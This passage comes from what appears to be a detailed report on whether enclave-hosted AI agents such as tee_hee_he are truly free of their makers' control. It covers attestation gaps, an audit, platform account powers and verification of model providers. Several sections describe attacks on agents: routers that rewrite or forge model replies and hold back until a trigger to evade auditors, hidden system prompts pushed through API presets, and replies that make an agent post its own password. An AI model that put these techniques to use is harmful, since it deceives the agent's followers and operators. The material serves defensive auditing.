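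Phala and the makers do not seem to have confirmed this explanation. A nonzero RTMR0 complicates it, because something must have recorded a measurement there. That might be the measurement of some host-supplied settings, which EDK II lists separately from the optional feature.

The zeros are therefore not a sign of tampering, but they leave the fourth link unverified. According to Dstack's attestation guide, written for a later version, the initrd makes the entries in RTMR3. If tee_hee_he's version worked the same way, an altered initrd could have written the three correct hashes and then loaded something else. RTMR1 and RTMR2 would normally have exposed the alteration.

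Another field of the quote, MRTD, does not close the gap, because it covers only the firmware, as both zkSecurity and Dstack's guide explain. Nous Research and Teleport instead describe it as a hash of the entire virtual machine image. Phala suggests starting the published base image with the same settings and comparing the registers, which would not have helped either. RTMR1 and RTMR2 would again contain zeros, but if the firmware recorded nothing there, they would contain zeros with any other kernel too.

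To exploit this, someone would have had to supply a different kernel or initrd when the machine started, which the host can do. Phala was probably the host, since it refers to the base image "dumped from our server", although the makers wrote that they could shut the machine down. The quote therefore protected followers better against makers acting alone than against makers who had the host's help. Later versions record the boot software properly, and the example quote in Phala's *attestation fields* has values in all four registers.

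### Finding the account name

Phala's instructions print the four registers but not the report data, so someone who follows them learns which program ran but not which X account it took over. To identify the account, the checker has to decode the published quote and look for the name.

The account name may not be readable in the quote. According to its instructions from that period, Dstack hashed any report data the program supplied before passing it to the chip. If tee_hee_he's version did this, a checker has to hash the account name in the exact format the program used and compare the result with the quote.

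### What attestation cannot show about the TEE token

Phala claims that attestation rules out a link with the TEE memecoin, but this can be true only of the agent, not of its makers. Even for the agent, the claim depends on every part of the chain of trust, including the hidden settings and the unrecorded kernel. Ethereum's public log shows which address created the token, so anyone who knows the agent's address can test the claim more directly by comparing the two addresses.

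The quote doesn't help an outsider judge the developers, because every measurement in it would have been the same if one of them had created the token from a laptop or told a friend when the announcement was coming.

Ethereum's log might show a connection between the makers and the token, such as a payment from the token's creator to an address known to belong to one of the makers. But it could not rule one out, since anyone can open a new address without giving a name, and private agreements do not appear in the log. No evidence appears to connect the two, but followers had only the makers' word that there was no connection.

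### Better ways to build and compare

Dstack's developers have since closed several of the gaps. The April 2026 notes in Dstack's *Releases* state that the operating system images are reproducible and provide a script that rebuilds them for comparison with the official files. Another tool calculates the expected register values from an image, and zkSecurity notes that it works on a computer without TDX hardware. The correct values can vary within a version because RTMR0 depends on the virtual hardware. The example in *computing measurements* gives the tool the number of processors and graphics chips, the amount of memory and the version of the virtual machine software.

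With so many inputs, an uncompromised machine can fail the comparison. In May 2026 Dstack released a version with updated firmware that made 17 entries in RTMR0 instead of 13. Dstack's key-management service was still checking for the old value, so it could not validate machines running the new version. The developers published a fix four days later. A checker who finds a mismatch should therefore look for an innocent cause as well as an attack.

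Some developers find reproducible builds too difficult for complicated programs. *Verifying TEE Applications* describes an alternative in which an enclave builds the image. The build runs on a Dstack machine, which fetches one exact version of the source code and compiles it, and the checker can verify the machine's own software. A quote links the source to the finished image, so the checker can verify the quote instead of repeating the build.

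Building the program in an enclave makes the build easier to check but adds to what the checker has to trust. With a reproducible build, two strangers with ordinary computers can catch a dishonest builder. An enclave build requires trusting the hardware both to build the program and to run it. The enclave will also build in any malicious library the source code uses. *Verifying TEE Applications* warns that the method guarantees the integrity of the build but not the quality of the code.

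The guide lists Dstack's key-management service among the parts built this way, but *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes the service's programs as reproducible. A checker should therefore find out which method applies to the version in use.

Dstack also keeps public lists of approved hashes in smart contracts. Because the contracts are on a blockchain, everyone sees the same list and its history. A developer who kept the list on an ordinary website could change it without notice or show different versions to different visitors. Whoever has the right to add entries can still approve a bad program, so a checker has to read the code that each hash identifies and find out who controls the list.

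These improvements do not extend to every machine an agent might use. Dstack's version for Google's cloud first appeared as a test release, and its guide says that scripts for rebuilding the image were not yet available. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review of enclave hosting by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google signs and publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines but does not publish the source code. It also reports that the source code for the corresponding layer on Microsoft's Azure is public, but that outsiders cannot confirm that a running machine uses it. The review also describes physical attacks that forge quotes, which comparing hashes would not detect.

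### The zkSecurity audit

Phala hired zkSecurity to examine parts of Dstack between 26 May and 13 June 2025. Two consultants reported 14 findings: one high-severity, seven medium, four low and two informational. The table lists the findings that matter most to someone checking an agent.

| Finding | Severity | What could go wrong | Phala's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dstack used the Config-A firmware | High | Its design trusts the host's virtual machine software | Moved to Config-B, designed for an untrusted host |
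| A configuration file could name its image by a label such as "latest" | Medium | Someone could replace the image without changing the file's hash | Agreed to require fixed hashes in its guidance for production use |
| The host could replace encrypted settings | Medium | The program might run with values chosen by the host | Expanded the documentation and planned an authentication mechanism |
| The production image contained a remote-management program | Medium | A host that managed to start it could take over the machine | Removed the program |
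| The host could read the program's printed output by default | Low | An error message might reveal a secret | Planned to switch this off in production |
| The quote checker ignored Intel's list of revoked certificates | Low | It might accept a quote signed with a stolen key | Added the check |

The weakness found in labels also appears in Marlin's example configuration, which requests the "latest" version. Phala responded by changing its guidance, so a checker still has to check how each agent's configuration names its images.

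Dstack encrypts the agent's settings with a public key that belongs to the application, and only the enclave can decrypt them. But the host can also obtain the public key and use it to encrypt different values, which the enclave accepts as long as the configuration file lists the variables' names. So the host cannot read the agent's API key but could replace it with another.

zkSecurity advises users to look through that list for strange names. One example is LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load extra code into the programs it starts. A developer who wanted a backdoor could allow this variable, publish the configuration openly and supply the harmful value later.

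The finding about printed output matters for an agent like tee_hee_he, whose makers planned to recover its password from a debug log. If a fault had made the program print the password on the first day, the lockout would have ended that day, even though the code and the quote had not changed.

The audit does not cover tee_hee_he itself, which had run on an early version of Dstack seven months before. The consultants also left Dstack's key-management service for a later audit.

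### Testing what the code does

Once all the hashes match, the checker knows which source code is running, but a fault in that code could still give a person control. Andrew Miller, whose earlier design inspired Dstack, wrote a procedure for auditing the code, *Auditing a project*, which is meant to be simple enough for an AI coding agent to carry out.

The auditor first looks for the project's trust claim, the promise that users rely on. If the developers have not stated one, the auditor reports that as the first finding. The auditor then works out the invariants, the conditions that must always hold for the claim to be true, and looks for anything that could break them, such as an outside request, a stored file or a false clock.

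The auditor needs to both read the code and run a copy on an ordinary computer, where they can inspect the program's files and interfere with it in ways that the real enclave should prevent. Miller suggests hostile tests such as sending malformed requests, changing stored data, stopping the program halfway through a task and sending several requests at once.

One of Miller's examples is a program that keeps a key secret until a time the user chooses. The auditor asks for the key just before and just after that time, replaces one of the program's time sources with a false one, and restores an old copy of its data to see whether that releases the key early.

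The same method would work for tee_hee_he. It claimed that only the enclave could use the account for seven days, so one invariant is that the password must not appear in the log before the seven days end. An auditor could run a copy with a test account, move its clock forward by a week and see whether it prints the password. If it does, the auditor has to find out who could change the clock on the real machine. A second invariant is that the program must not request a quote unless the password reset worked. The auditor could test this by connecting the copy to an imitation of X that rejects the new password.

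Miller asks auditors to publish a signed report that names the exact version of the code, lists every probe and its result, and states what they did not examine. The report should also say in plain language how confident the auditors are. Followers could read such a report even though most of them will never read an agent's code.

### Does anyone check?

There seems to be no public count of how many deployed agents publish enough for an outsider to follow the whole chain. On Dstack, a setting in the configuration file controls whether the machine's measurement information is public, and it is off in one of the examples in zkSecurity's report.

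Software probably does most of the checking. Dstack's key-management service compares an application's measurements with approved ones before it issues keys. *Verifying TEE Applications* describes users who leave verification to Dstack's gateway, the service that connects them to the application. Users don't have to do anything, but they rely on these services and on whoever approves the measurements.

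People who want to check for themselves have had little help. In 2025 zkSecurity found that Phala's production checklist advised operators on secure deployment but did not explain how users could assess someone else's machine. Phala then added more documentation. *RFC*, a proposal on Miller's site, describes a hosting platform where any visitor should be able to find out what code is running and whether it has changed since their last visit.

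The only published check of tee_hee_he appears to be by Phala, which had an interest in the result because its framework ran the agent. Phala's instructions did not cover the account name and gave no way to determine what the hidden settings or the boot software were. One careful, published check by an independent expert would have served all the agent's followers.

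## Can the language model behind the agent be used to control it?

A checker could confirm every hash in tee_hee_he's chain of evidence and read all its code, and still not know who wrote its posts. The enclave ran the agent's loop, but the text of its posts came from outside, through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to the companies that run language models. Someone at OpenRouter or at one of those companies could have typed a post by hand and returned it as the model's answer. The enclave would have published it with no change to any measurement.

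Nous Research openly accepted this reliance on OpenRouter. The makers put the accounts, the database of past exchanges and the loop inside the enclave but left the model outside. They had also written that an agent's memory, loop and model may be public but must be tamper-proof, and the model did not meet that standard.

In many of these designs, the language model is as large a security gap as any, because it makes the agent's choices. A person who controls the model's replies hardly needs the agent's password. But tee_hee_he claimed independence from its makers, so a dishonest employee at OpenRouter would not have made the claim false. The makers themselves would have needed a way to control the replies, such as through the OpenRouter account or the address to which the agent sent its prompts.

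### What an encrypted connection proves

When a program opens an encrypted connection to a website, the server presents a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches that a public key belongs to that domain name. The server then proves that it has the matching private key, and the two sides agree on new keys to encrypt the rest of the connection. An agent's connection ends inside its enclave, so the host can delay or block the traffic but can't read or change it. If the published code connects only to OpenRouter and checks the certificate, an outsider can conclude that the text of a post came from OpenRouter's server.

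The certificate doesn't show which model ran. A reply usually includes the model's name, but the server fills in that field and could enter any name. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for oracles, the components that fetch web data for smart contracts. An oracle can ensure that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is correct.

A router such as OpenRouter adds a second connection that the agent never sees. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a router decrypts the agent's request and opens its own encrypted connection to the model provider. The whole exchange is readable on the router. The agent can't tell whether the router returned the provider's exact response or a substitute.

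### Swapped models and altered replies

Some sellers pass off one model as another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where they get them. The study tested eight models at each of three resellers. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The study excluded OpenRouter because it discloses its routes, so these results are not evidence against it.

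Resellers who swap models usually do so to save money, but someone who wants to steer an agent can keep the right model and change a few of its replies. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites one study that found malicious routers in use and another that showed how an intermediary can rewrite a model's reply before the agent acts on it. Xie and colleagues add that a router can wait for a chosen keyword or a certain number of requests before it starts changing replies, so that an auditor who sends test questions sees only unaltered ones.

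A provider can also change which model a name refers to without being dishonest. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider's ordinary operations can break the link between a name and a particular model, even though the provider still considers it the same model.

### Whoever owns the API account

An agent's requests carry an API key that belongs to someone's account. tee_hee_he's makers supplied its keys at launch, so they probably owned its OpenRouter account.

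The owner of the account that an agent uses to reach its model may be able to change what the model reads. OpenRouter's *Presets* describes named bundles of settings that can include the choice of model, the system prompt (a standing instruction given to the model before everything else) and the routing. If the agent's code uses a preset, the owner can change all of these from a web page, and OpenRouter always uses the latest version. The owner of a supposedly independent agent could therefore add an instruction to praise a certain token without changing the enclave's measurement.

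Unlike a preset, whose name a checker can spot in the source code, account-wide settings need not appear there. OpenRouter lets an account's owner switch on plugins such as web search for every request and stop individual requests from overriding them. According to OpenRouter's guide to guardrails, the owner can also cap a key's spending and restrict it to certain models, and OpenRouter answers requests for other models with an error. OpenRouter may not have offered all of this in October 2024, but the makers could always have silenced the agent by letting the account's credit run out, though that would not have let them speak for it.

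Credential rotation could partly close this gap, as it did for the X developer app in Marlin's service. The enclave would replace the API account's password, delete all other keys and check that the organisation has no other members, since any member can use its presets. Whoever pays the bill could still cut off the agent's access to the model by not paying.

Even a provider with no interest in the agent can stop it, because, as Hu and colleagues note, retiring a model's interface halts an agent as surely as banning its account. If developers name one exact model in the measured code, the agent stops when the provider withdraws that model. If they put the name in a preset or a setting, the agent can keep running after the model is withdrawn, but somebody decides what replaces it.

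### An address that points elsewhere

If a hidden configuration value sets the address of the model server, as may have happened with tee_hee_he, the makers could connect the agent to their own computer instead. The encrypted connection would work normally once they had a certificate for their own domain, which anyone can get in minutes. That certificate would prove to the agent that it was talking to its makers' server, but nobody would be checking it.

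Replacing the model provider's address takes one line of code. Zhang and colleagues found the resellers they studied by searching public code for projects that had replaced an official provider's address with a reseller's but kept the official model name. A reader who checked only the name would not have noticed the change. Developers can remedy this just as simply by writing the address into the measured code.

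### Two agents with the same untrusted model

How much power these routes give depends on what the agent's code does with the model's replies. Two imaginary agents can illustrate this. Both run in perfect enclaves and use a model that a stranger secretly controls.

Agent A posts the model's reply word for word every half hour. Agent B gives grants to artists from a $10,000 fund. Once a day, its code shows the model the work of five artists and prompts it for a number from 0 to 5. Zero means no grant, and a number from 1 to 5 sends $50 to the corresponding artist's address, which is fixed in the code. The code treats any other reply as zero and announces each payment in a fixed sentence.

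| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in a week | 336 | 7 |
| Choices open to the stranger each time | Any text that fits in a post | Six |
| Worst result in a week | Any false statement in the agent's name, perhaps one that moves a token's price | $350 to one favoured artist |
| Out of the stranger's reach | The account's password | The password, other recipients, larger sums, the wording of posts |
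| If the stranger stops replying | The agent falls silent | The agent makes no grants |

In both cases, the stranger makes every decision that the code leaves open. Agent B's developers could prove that nobody can make it pay more than $50 a day or pay anyone who isn't on the list, since those limits are in the measured code, but they could not prove that no human picked today's artist. Agent A's developers can prove only that its posts came from a particular server, so its followers, much like Truth Terminal's, can't verify whether a human chose what it posted.

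Agent B could also ask models from three unrelated companies and pay only when at least two agree, provided that it contacts each company directly. One dishonest company could then decide the outcome only when the other two models disagree. Agent A can't do this, because three models will almost never write the same post.

An agent that carries out whatever command the model returns is particularly vulnerable. Xie and colleagues point out that a router can rewrite a command in perfectly valid form, so checking the format doesn't help, and that the harm depends on what the agent's tools can reach. If one of those tools can read files inside the enclave, whoever controls the replies could have the agent look up its own password and post it. The agent would then lose exclusive control, even though the hardware was working as designed.

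### Can anyone detect a substitution?

A customer without access to the provider's computers can only study the replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how much a customer can learn this way. They used a statistical test of whether replies from the service and replies from a genuine copy of the advertised model could come from the same source.

A provider trying to avoid detection might serve a quantised version of the model, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and so costs less to run. It might also swap models for only some requests, recognise test questions and use the promised model to answer them, or withhold technical data that would help the tester.

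| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Train a program to tell two models' writing apart | 49–52% correct on full against quantised models, the same as guessing |
| Identity questions | Ask the model what it is | Right about size or precision less than 5% of the time; a hidden instruction could make it give a false name |
| Model equality testing | Compare the statistical spread of many replies | Weak for small models; for larger ones it failed if the provider swapped only 20% of replies |
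| Benchmarks | Compare exam scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.17 on one exam and its quantised version 77.84 |
| Exact matching | Make the model always choose its likeliest next word, then compare texts | Services never exactly matched a local copy over 100 prompts |
| Log probabilities | Compare the probabilities that the model gave to each word | The best software method, but it needs a local copy and data that many providers withhold |

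Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider. However, quantisation is a hard test because a quantised model is nearly identical to the original. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier that failed this test told entirely different models apart about 98% of the time.

Newer tests are much better at catching a complete swap. *KBF* (2026) reports detecting all 155 substitutions it tried across 16 services, with no false alarms. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that models asked for a random number or colour give some answers more often than others. They put five such questions to a trusted copy 1,000 times each and to the suspect service 50 times each, then tested whether the answers differed by more than chance would explain. For the four models they studied most closely, the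 test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and its 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

At that price, the agent could test its model every day. It would have to run the test from inside the enclave, because the provider can identify the agent by its key and could answer it differently from a follower running the same test. At the usual 5% threshold, an honest provider would fail a daily test about once every 20 days, so the code would need to repeat a failed test before acting on the result.

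Miao and colleagues found that changed settings can trigger the alarm even when the model is the right one. A company checking its supplier would find this a nuisance, but an agent's followers might welcome it because they would want to know about a secretly added instruction. The effect varied between models, so the absence of an alarm doesn't rule out such an instruction.

These tests can catch a single forged post only by chance. Someone who returns 335 of the genuine model's replies in a week and writes one more personally will pass every test unless one happens to fall on the forged reply. A single forgery may be enough if the agent's posts can move money.

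### Removing the router

Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS that handles the readable text only inside an enclave. The agent checks the router's attestation quote before sending anything, and the enclave can pass requests only to providers whose addresses are in its measured code. The code that handles the text is 851 lines long, short enough for someone to read, and it adds about six milliseconds to each request. AEGIS blocked all four kinds of router attack they tried.

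AEGIS works with existing providers because it requires nothing from them, but this also means it has to assume that the provider and the model are honest. It would have prevented OpenRouter's staff from writing tee_hee_he's posts, but not the model provider's staff. An agent that calls the provider directly gets much of the same benefit, though it loses the router's choice of models.

### Running the model in an enclave

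A stronger remedy is to use an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download. The agent's code loads the weights inside the enclave, compares their hash with one in the published code and does not start the agent if the hashes differ. The agent then does not depend on a model provider, an API account or a server address.

An ordinary enclave protects only the main processor, which runs all but small models slowly. Larger ones need a graphics processor (GPU), and Nvidia has built enclave features into its GPUs since the H100 generation. The confidential virtual machine sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, which protects the data in its own memory. Cai and colleagues measured the cost in 2025 with a small model, Llama 3 8B, on one H100:

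| | Without enclave | With enclave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token (word fragment), one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

This would hardly affect an agent that posts twice an hour. The bigger problem would be justifying the GPU. At 99 tokens a second, generating a day's 48 posts of 100 tokens each takes less than a minute, so the machine would be idle for almost the whole day.

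Sxysama, an agent with two personalities in separate enclaves, reportedly had a GPU enclave. According to *TEE.CEO*, a post on the Flashbots forum, the private personality ran on an H200 GPU with a 70-billion-parameter "custom engine", and the public one ran on Intel TDX alongside tee_hee_he. But the post describes the engine as "Gemini x OpenAI x Hallway". Google does not release Gemini's weights, so nobody outside Google could have loaded that model into Sxysama's enclave. If the agent called Gemini over the network, it had the same gap as tee_hee_he, despite the GPU.

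### Buying signed answers

Many agents can share a GPU if an inference service, a company that runs models for others, signs its answers. Cai and colleagues describe most of the necessary parts, and an agent could use them as follows:

1. The service loads its program into an enclave with a GPU. The program generates a key pair and hashes the model's weights.
2. The enclave produces a quote that covers the program and includes the public key in its report data.
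3. The agent's code checks the quote and compares the program and the weights with the hashes it expects.
4. The agent sends its prompt with a fresh random number, over a connection that ends inside the service's enclave.
5. The service signs the prompt, the random number and the answer together, and the agent discards any answer without a valid signature.

If the agent publishes the signed answers, its followers can check which model wrote each post and what prompt it received. Followers of tee_hee_he never learned either. The service's staff could still refuse to answer, but they could not invent a reply without breaking the hardware or finding a fault in the program.

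The method also partly works for a secret model. A company can keep its weights private and publish only their hash, which would show customers that the model hasn't changed since then without revealing what it is. The company could still have trained the model to favour a certain token before publishing the hash. Publishing the weights doesn't fully rule this out either, since a model can contain triggers that nobody has found.

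Cai and colleagues thought the main obstacle was getting providers to cooperate. It is hard to find a named agent whose published code rejects unsigned answers. Developers who insist on signed answers will mostly have to choose an open-weight model.

### The price of an open-weight model

That choice somewhat reduces quality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Public benchmarks may overstate how well the open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret.

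Even a ten-month gap hardly matters for an agent that jokes on social media, such as Truth Terminal, which used a modified open-weight model. But an agent that trades against others that use the newest closed models could lose money because of the gap.

Open-weight models don't have to cost more to use than closed ones. Miao and colleagues report that in September 2026, a million tokens of output cost $0.15 from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and $2.20 from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The closed models ranged from $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna to $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. These prices are for ordinary access, without attestation. An agent with its own confidential GPU pays for the whole machine, however much it writes.

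An agent that keeps its own copy of the weights also no longer depends on a provider to keep the model available. But the copy never improves, and if the measured code contains its hash, replacing the weights means changing the code.

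## Can a platform take the account away or give it back?

An agent that runs its own model in its own enclave still posts through somebody else's website. An account on X is an entry in X's database, which records a name, a linked email address, data for checking the password and whether X has suspended the account. X can edit all of it. When the tee_hee_he program set a password that no person had seen, it changed what outsiders must prove to log in, but it didn't limit what X could do to the account.

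X can still hand the account to a person, suspend it, or change the rules and prices the agent depends on. tee_hee_he's makers claimed only that they themselves had no access to the account. X's powers would make that claim false only if the makers could get X to use those powers for them.

### Asking support for the account

One version of the makers' announcement lists contacting support among the ways a developer could regain control. Their program had no step to prevent this, because X has no setting that disables account recovery through support. Whether the makers could recover the account this way depended on what X's staff would accept as proof of ownership.

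According to X's current help page *Help with email address access*, someone who can access neither the linked email address nor the verified phone number gets no further help, and X won't even deactivate the account or free its username. People who believe their account was hijacked can file a request with the username and the date they last had access. According to X's *Help with my compromised account*, the reply goes to "the email address you associated with the compromised X account". If that means the address now linked to the account, the reply would have gone to the Cock.li mailbox, which only the enclave could open. If it also covers an address that a hijacker has since replaced, a maker's old address might have been enough to recover the account.

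Phone numbers are a clearer weakness. If someone verifies a number that used to be on the account, X reviews the request and may restore the number. That person can then reset the password by text message. The tee_hee_he program deleted any linked number, but X could still restore it under this rule. The makers don't seem to have said whether the account ever had a number, and X's rules may have been different in October 2024.

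A maker who asked for the account back would also have had a convincing case that it had been hijacked. X's listed signs of hijacking include a password that no longer works and changes to account details that the owner didn't make, and rotating the credentials produces both. X seems to offer no way to submit an attestation quote as proof that the owner gave up the account on purpose.

Developers could avoid the phone problem by starting with an account that has never had a number, but this has become harder. X now requires a verified phone number from anyone who buys credits for its API, the interface through which programs post. In Marlin's design, the agent's own account owns the developer app, so that account would presumably have to buy the credits. The number would probably belong to a person, who might be able to use it to recover the account. If a separate developer account buys the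 credits instead, its owner can stop the agent from posting.

Support policies vary, so anyone checking an agent should read its platform's policy. GitLab's *Lost Email Account*, for example, is the code-hosting site's procedure for users who have lost access to every email address on their account and want staff to change the address.

People inside a platform, or intruders with the same tools, can take over an account without going through the support desk. In July 2020 hackers tricked Twitter employees and used the company's internal tools to take over well-known accounts, including Barack Obama's, without needing the owners' passwords. They then posted a Bitcoin scam from those accounts.

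An enclave that regularly rechecked the account's settings would detect such a takeover only after it happened. These checks might also require the enclave to operate a browser, which X forbids.

### Suspension

Under X's *Automation rules* (2026), scripting the website instead of using the API may lead to permanent suspension. Both tee_hee_he and Marlin's service reset their passwords with a scripted browser, so the procedure that locks the operator out of the account breaks X's current rules.

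Other rules fit these agents badly too. X wants a bot's profile to state who operates it and to link to an account that a human manages, for accountability and contact. The people who launched an agent could name themselves there without having its password, but calling themselves its operators would contradict their claim that they can't operate it. Bots that use AI to write replies need X's prior written approval. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) adds that, from 9 October 2026, users are responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf. Whoever accepted the terms for an agent's account presumably remains responsible for it, even if they can no longer log in.

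X can also suspend an agent that has broken no rule. ConductAtlas' *Account Termination for Commercial Inviability or Legal Risk*, an archived record of X's terms from May 2026, quotes a clause that lets X close an account "for any other reason or no reason at our convenience", as far as the law allows. X's terms for the EU and the UK omit this clause.

X's developer agreement lets X suspend API access immediately and without notice for reasons that include a request from a court, a regulator or the police. A court that wanted to silence an agent like tee_hee_he could therefore write to X instead of finding the agent's makers or breaking into its enclave.

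An owner who objects has limited prospects in American courts. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* a federal court in California held that X was immune from claims over a suspended account. The court relied on Section 230, a law that protects online services from many lawsuits about how they handle users' content.

### Eliza Labs and Bankr

In June 2025, X suspended the accounts of Eliza Labs, which makes the ElizaOS toolkit for building AI agents, and its founder, Shaw Walters. They sued in August, asking for damages and the return of the account, according to CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization*.

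The lawsuit alleged that X extracted technical information about the company's agents before launching competing products. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* also reported claims that X gave no warning and demanded $50,000 a month for a licence. According to The Defiant, the plaintiffs said X refused to reactivate the accounts even after they complied with a cease-and-desist order.

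No court ruled on these allegations. In December both sides agreed to drop all claims (MLex, *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents*, 2025). A Texas court then dismissed the antitrust claims with prejudice (MLex, *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court*, 2025), so Eliza Labs cannot bring them again.

A suspension can also end quickly. The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash* (2025) describes an AI trading agent that X suspended on 9 October 2025 and restored within hours, after its users protested. The messaging service Telegram had also suspended the agent and had not restored it by the next day.

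Neither case is known to have involved an enclave, and there seems to be no public record of X suspending an enclave-hosted agent. Such an agent would probably have more trouble recovering its account. Eliza Labs could negotiate, comply with demands and sue, but an agent can do these things only if its code provides for them. If its makers appealed on its behalf and won, X would restore the account but would also have accepted them as its owners, and they might then be able to recover the password.

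### Changes to prices and rules

X charges for each API request. In X's July 2026 price list, a post cost $0.015, or $0.20 if it contained a link. On tee_hee_he's schedule of 48 posts a day, 30 days of posting would cost $21.60, or $288 if every post had a link. Reading a mention of the account cost $0.001 instead of the usual $0.005 if the account owned the developer app, as in Marlin's design.

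The cost is small, but someone has to keep paying it because X blocks requests when the credit runs out. Automatic top-ups need a saved payment method and stop working once the balance reaches zero, so an agent that runs out of credit cannot post until someone adds more by hand.

X can also change or withdraw any API feature, and developers must adapt at their own expense. In February 2026 it restricted automated replies on its free, pay-per-use and ordinary subscription plans, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Bots on those plans could still publish ordinary posts, and only enterprise customers and public-utility apps were exempt from the restriction. The makers of an agent that mainly talks with its followers would have had to change its code or apply for an enterprise plan.

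Nobody could have changed tee_hee_he's code during the seven days it ran. That hardly matters over a week, but an agent meant to run for years will probably face several platform changes that require new code. Its developers therefore have a practical reason to keep the right to update it, and they could use that right to take back control.

### Code, email and domain names

The code-hosting site GitHub banned the account that held tee_hee_he's public code, according to a note in one version of the makers' announcement. GitHub's reason does not seem to be public. The ban would not have stopped the agent, because its program was already in the enclave. But the repository also held the quote, which is the evidence that the enclave ran this code, so followers may have been unable to see either one while the page was down.

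Such removals can come without warning. Indicator describes how Roelof Temmingh, the creator of an investigation tool called Maltego, was adding links to a GitHub page when the page and his account disappeared from public view. Developers can easily protect themselves by publishing copies elsewhere. A copy from any source works as long as its hash matches the quote.

An email provider has much more power over the agent. Cock.li's administrators could presumably have reset the mailbox's password, used the mailbox to take over the X account, and posted as tee_hee_he. An agent with its own mail server would instead depend on a domain registrar, the company that records who controls a domain name. The registrar could transfer the name to someone else, perhaps under a court order.

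### Money that an issuer can freeze

Companies also have this kind of control over some cryptocurrency. A stablecoin is a token pegged to a currency such as the dollar, usually issued by a company that holds reserves. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can block an address through a function in their Ethereum contracts. An agent at a blocked address can still sign transfers with its private key, but the token's contract rejects them. Tether can also destroy a blocked balance and issue the same amount to someone else, much as X could give an account to a new owner.

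Ether, Ethereum's own currency, has no issuer with such powers, so no company could have frozen the ether in tee_hee_he's wallet or restored access to it if the enclave had lost the key. Allen and colleagues list irreversible payments and accounts that need no registration among the features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI. They also say that public blockchains should in principle stay usable even when some of the parties who run them are hostile.

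### Would an attested login system help?

Nous Research wants platforms to run part of their login systems in attested enclaves. It writes that many large technology companies already do this for compliance and privacy reasons, but it names none. No major social network appears to let outsiders use attestation to verify who can log in to an account.

Besides guarding passwords, such a system would need published code that rejects every reset the current holder has not approved, including those requested by the platform's own staff. The servers that publish posts would also have to accept only posts authorised by the enclave, because otherwise an employee could insert a post directly into the database. These measures would not stop the platform from switching the account off.

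Platforms have good reasons to keep a way around the password, since people forget theirs and thieves steal accounts. A platform could perhaps offer accounts without one only to owners who ask for them and accept that nobody can help if they lose access.

### Speaking as the agent, or silencing it

Of all these powers, only some let a person speak as the agent.

| Power | Who has it | Can they speak as the agent? | Can they silence it? |
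|---|---|---|---|
| Give the account to a person | X, perhaps at an operator's request | Yes | Yes |
| Take over the linked mailbox | Email provider or domain registrar | Yes, by resetting the X password | Yes |
| Suspend the account or its API access | X, perhaps at a court's request | No | Yes |
| Change prices or rules | X | No | Yes, partly or completely |
| Remove the public code | GitHub | No | No, but checking becomes harder |
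| Freeze stablecoins | Issuer | No | No, but it can't spend them |

Followers can see that an account has gone quiet or that X has suspended it. X may also filter a bot's posts out of search results, which is harder to notice. A forged post looks like any other and can earn the forger a lot of money. In December 2024 an X user called Skely announced an advance sale for a token project, AI-Pool, and buyers sent more than 10,000 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, in less than two hours, according to Deep Tide TechFlow's *A tweet received 35,000 SOL, what is the AI-Pool* (2024). Someone who could post from an account that buyers trust could collect such payments at their own address.

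Signing posts with a key made in the enclave would protect readers who check the signatures, even if X gave the account to someone else.

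## What can whoever runs the machine still do?

Whoever controls an agent's machine can silence the agent even if X doesn't suspend its account. Nous Research and Teleport admitted that they could shut down tee_hee_he. A host can also slow the machine down, cut some of its connections, start it with an old disk, run a second copy or give it the wrong time, so they overstated the protection when they wrote that an administrator could influence its virtual machine only by stopping it entirely.

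Enclaves protect confidentiality and integrity but not availability, because a chip can't supply its own electricity or network connection. Cloud companies also need to be able to switch off customers who don't pay. zkSecurity explains that in Dstack, ordinary software on the host creates, suspends and terminates the confidential virtual machines. Companies that sell this kind of protection usually state this exception. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, for example, customers still have to trust the platform operator for availability.

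### Stopping and starving the agent

tee_hee_he posted every half hour, so its followers would have noticed within an hour or two if the host had switched it off. They couldn't have told whether the host, X, OpenRouter or a bug was responsible. If the wallet's private key existed only in the enclave's memory, switching off the machine would also have locked the money away from everyone, including the host.

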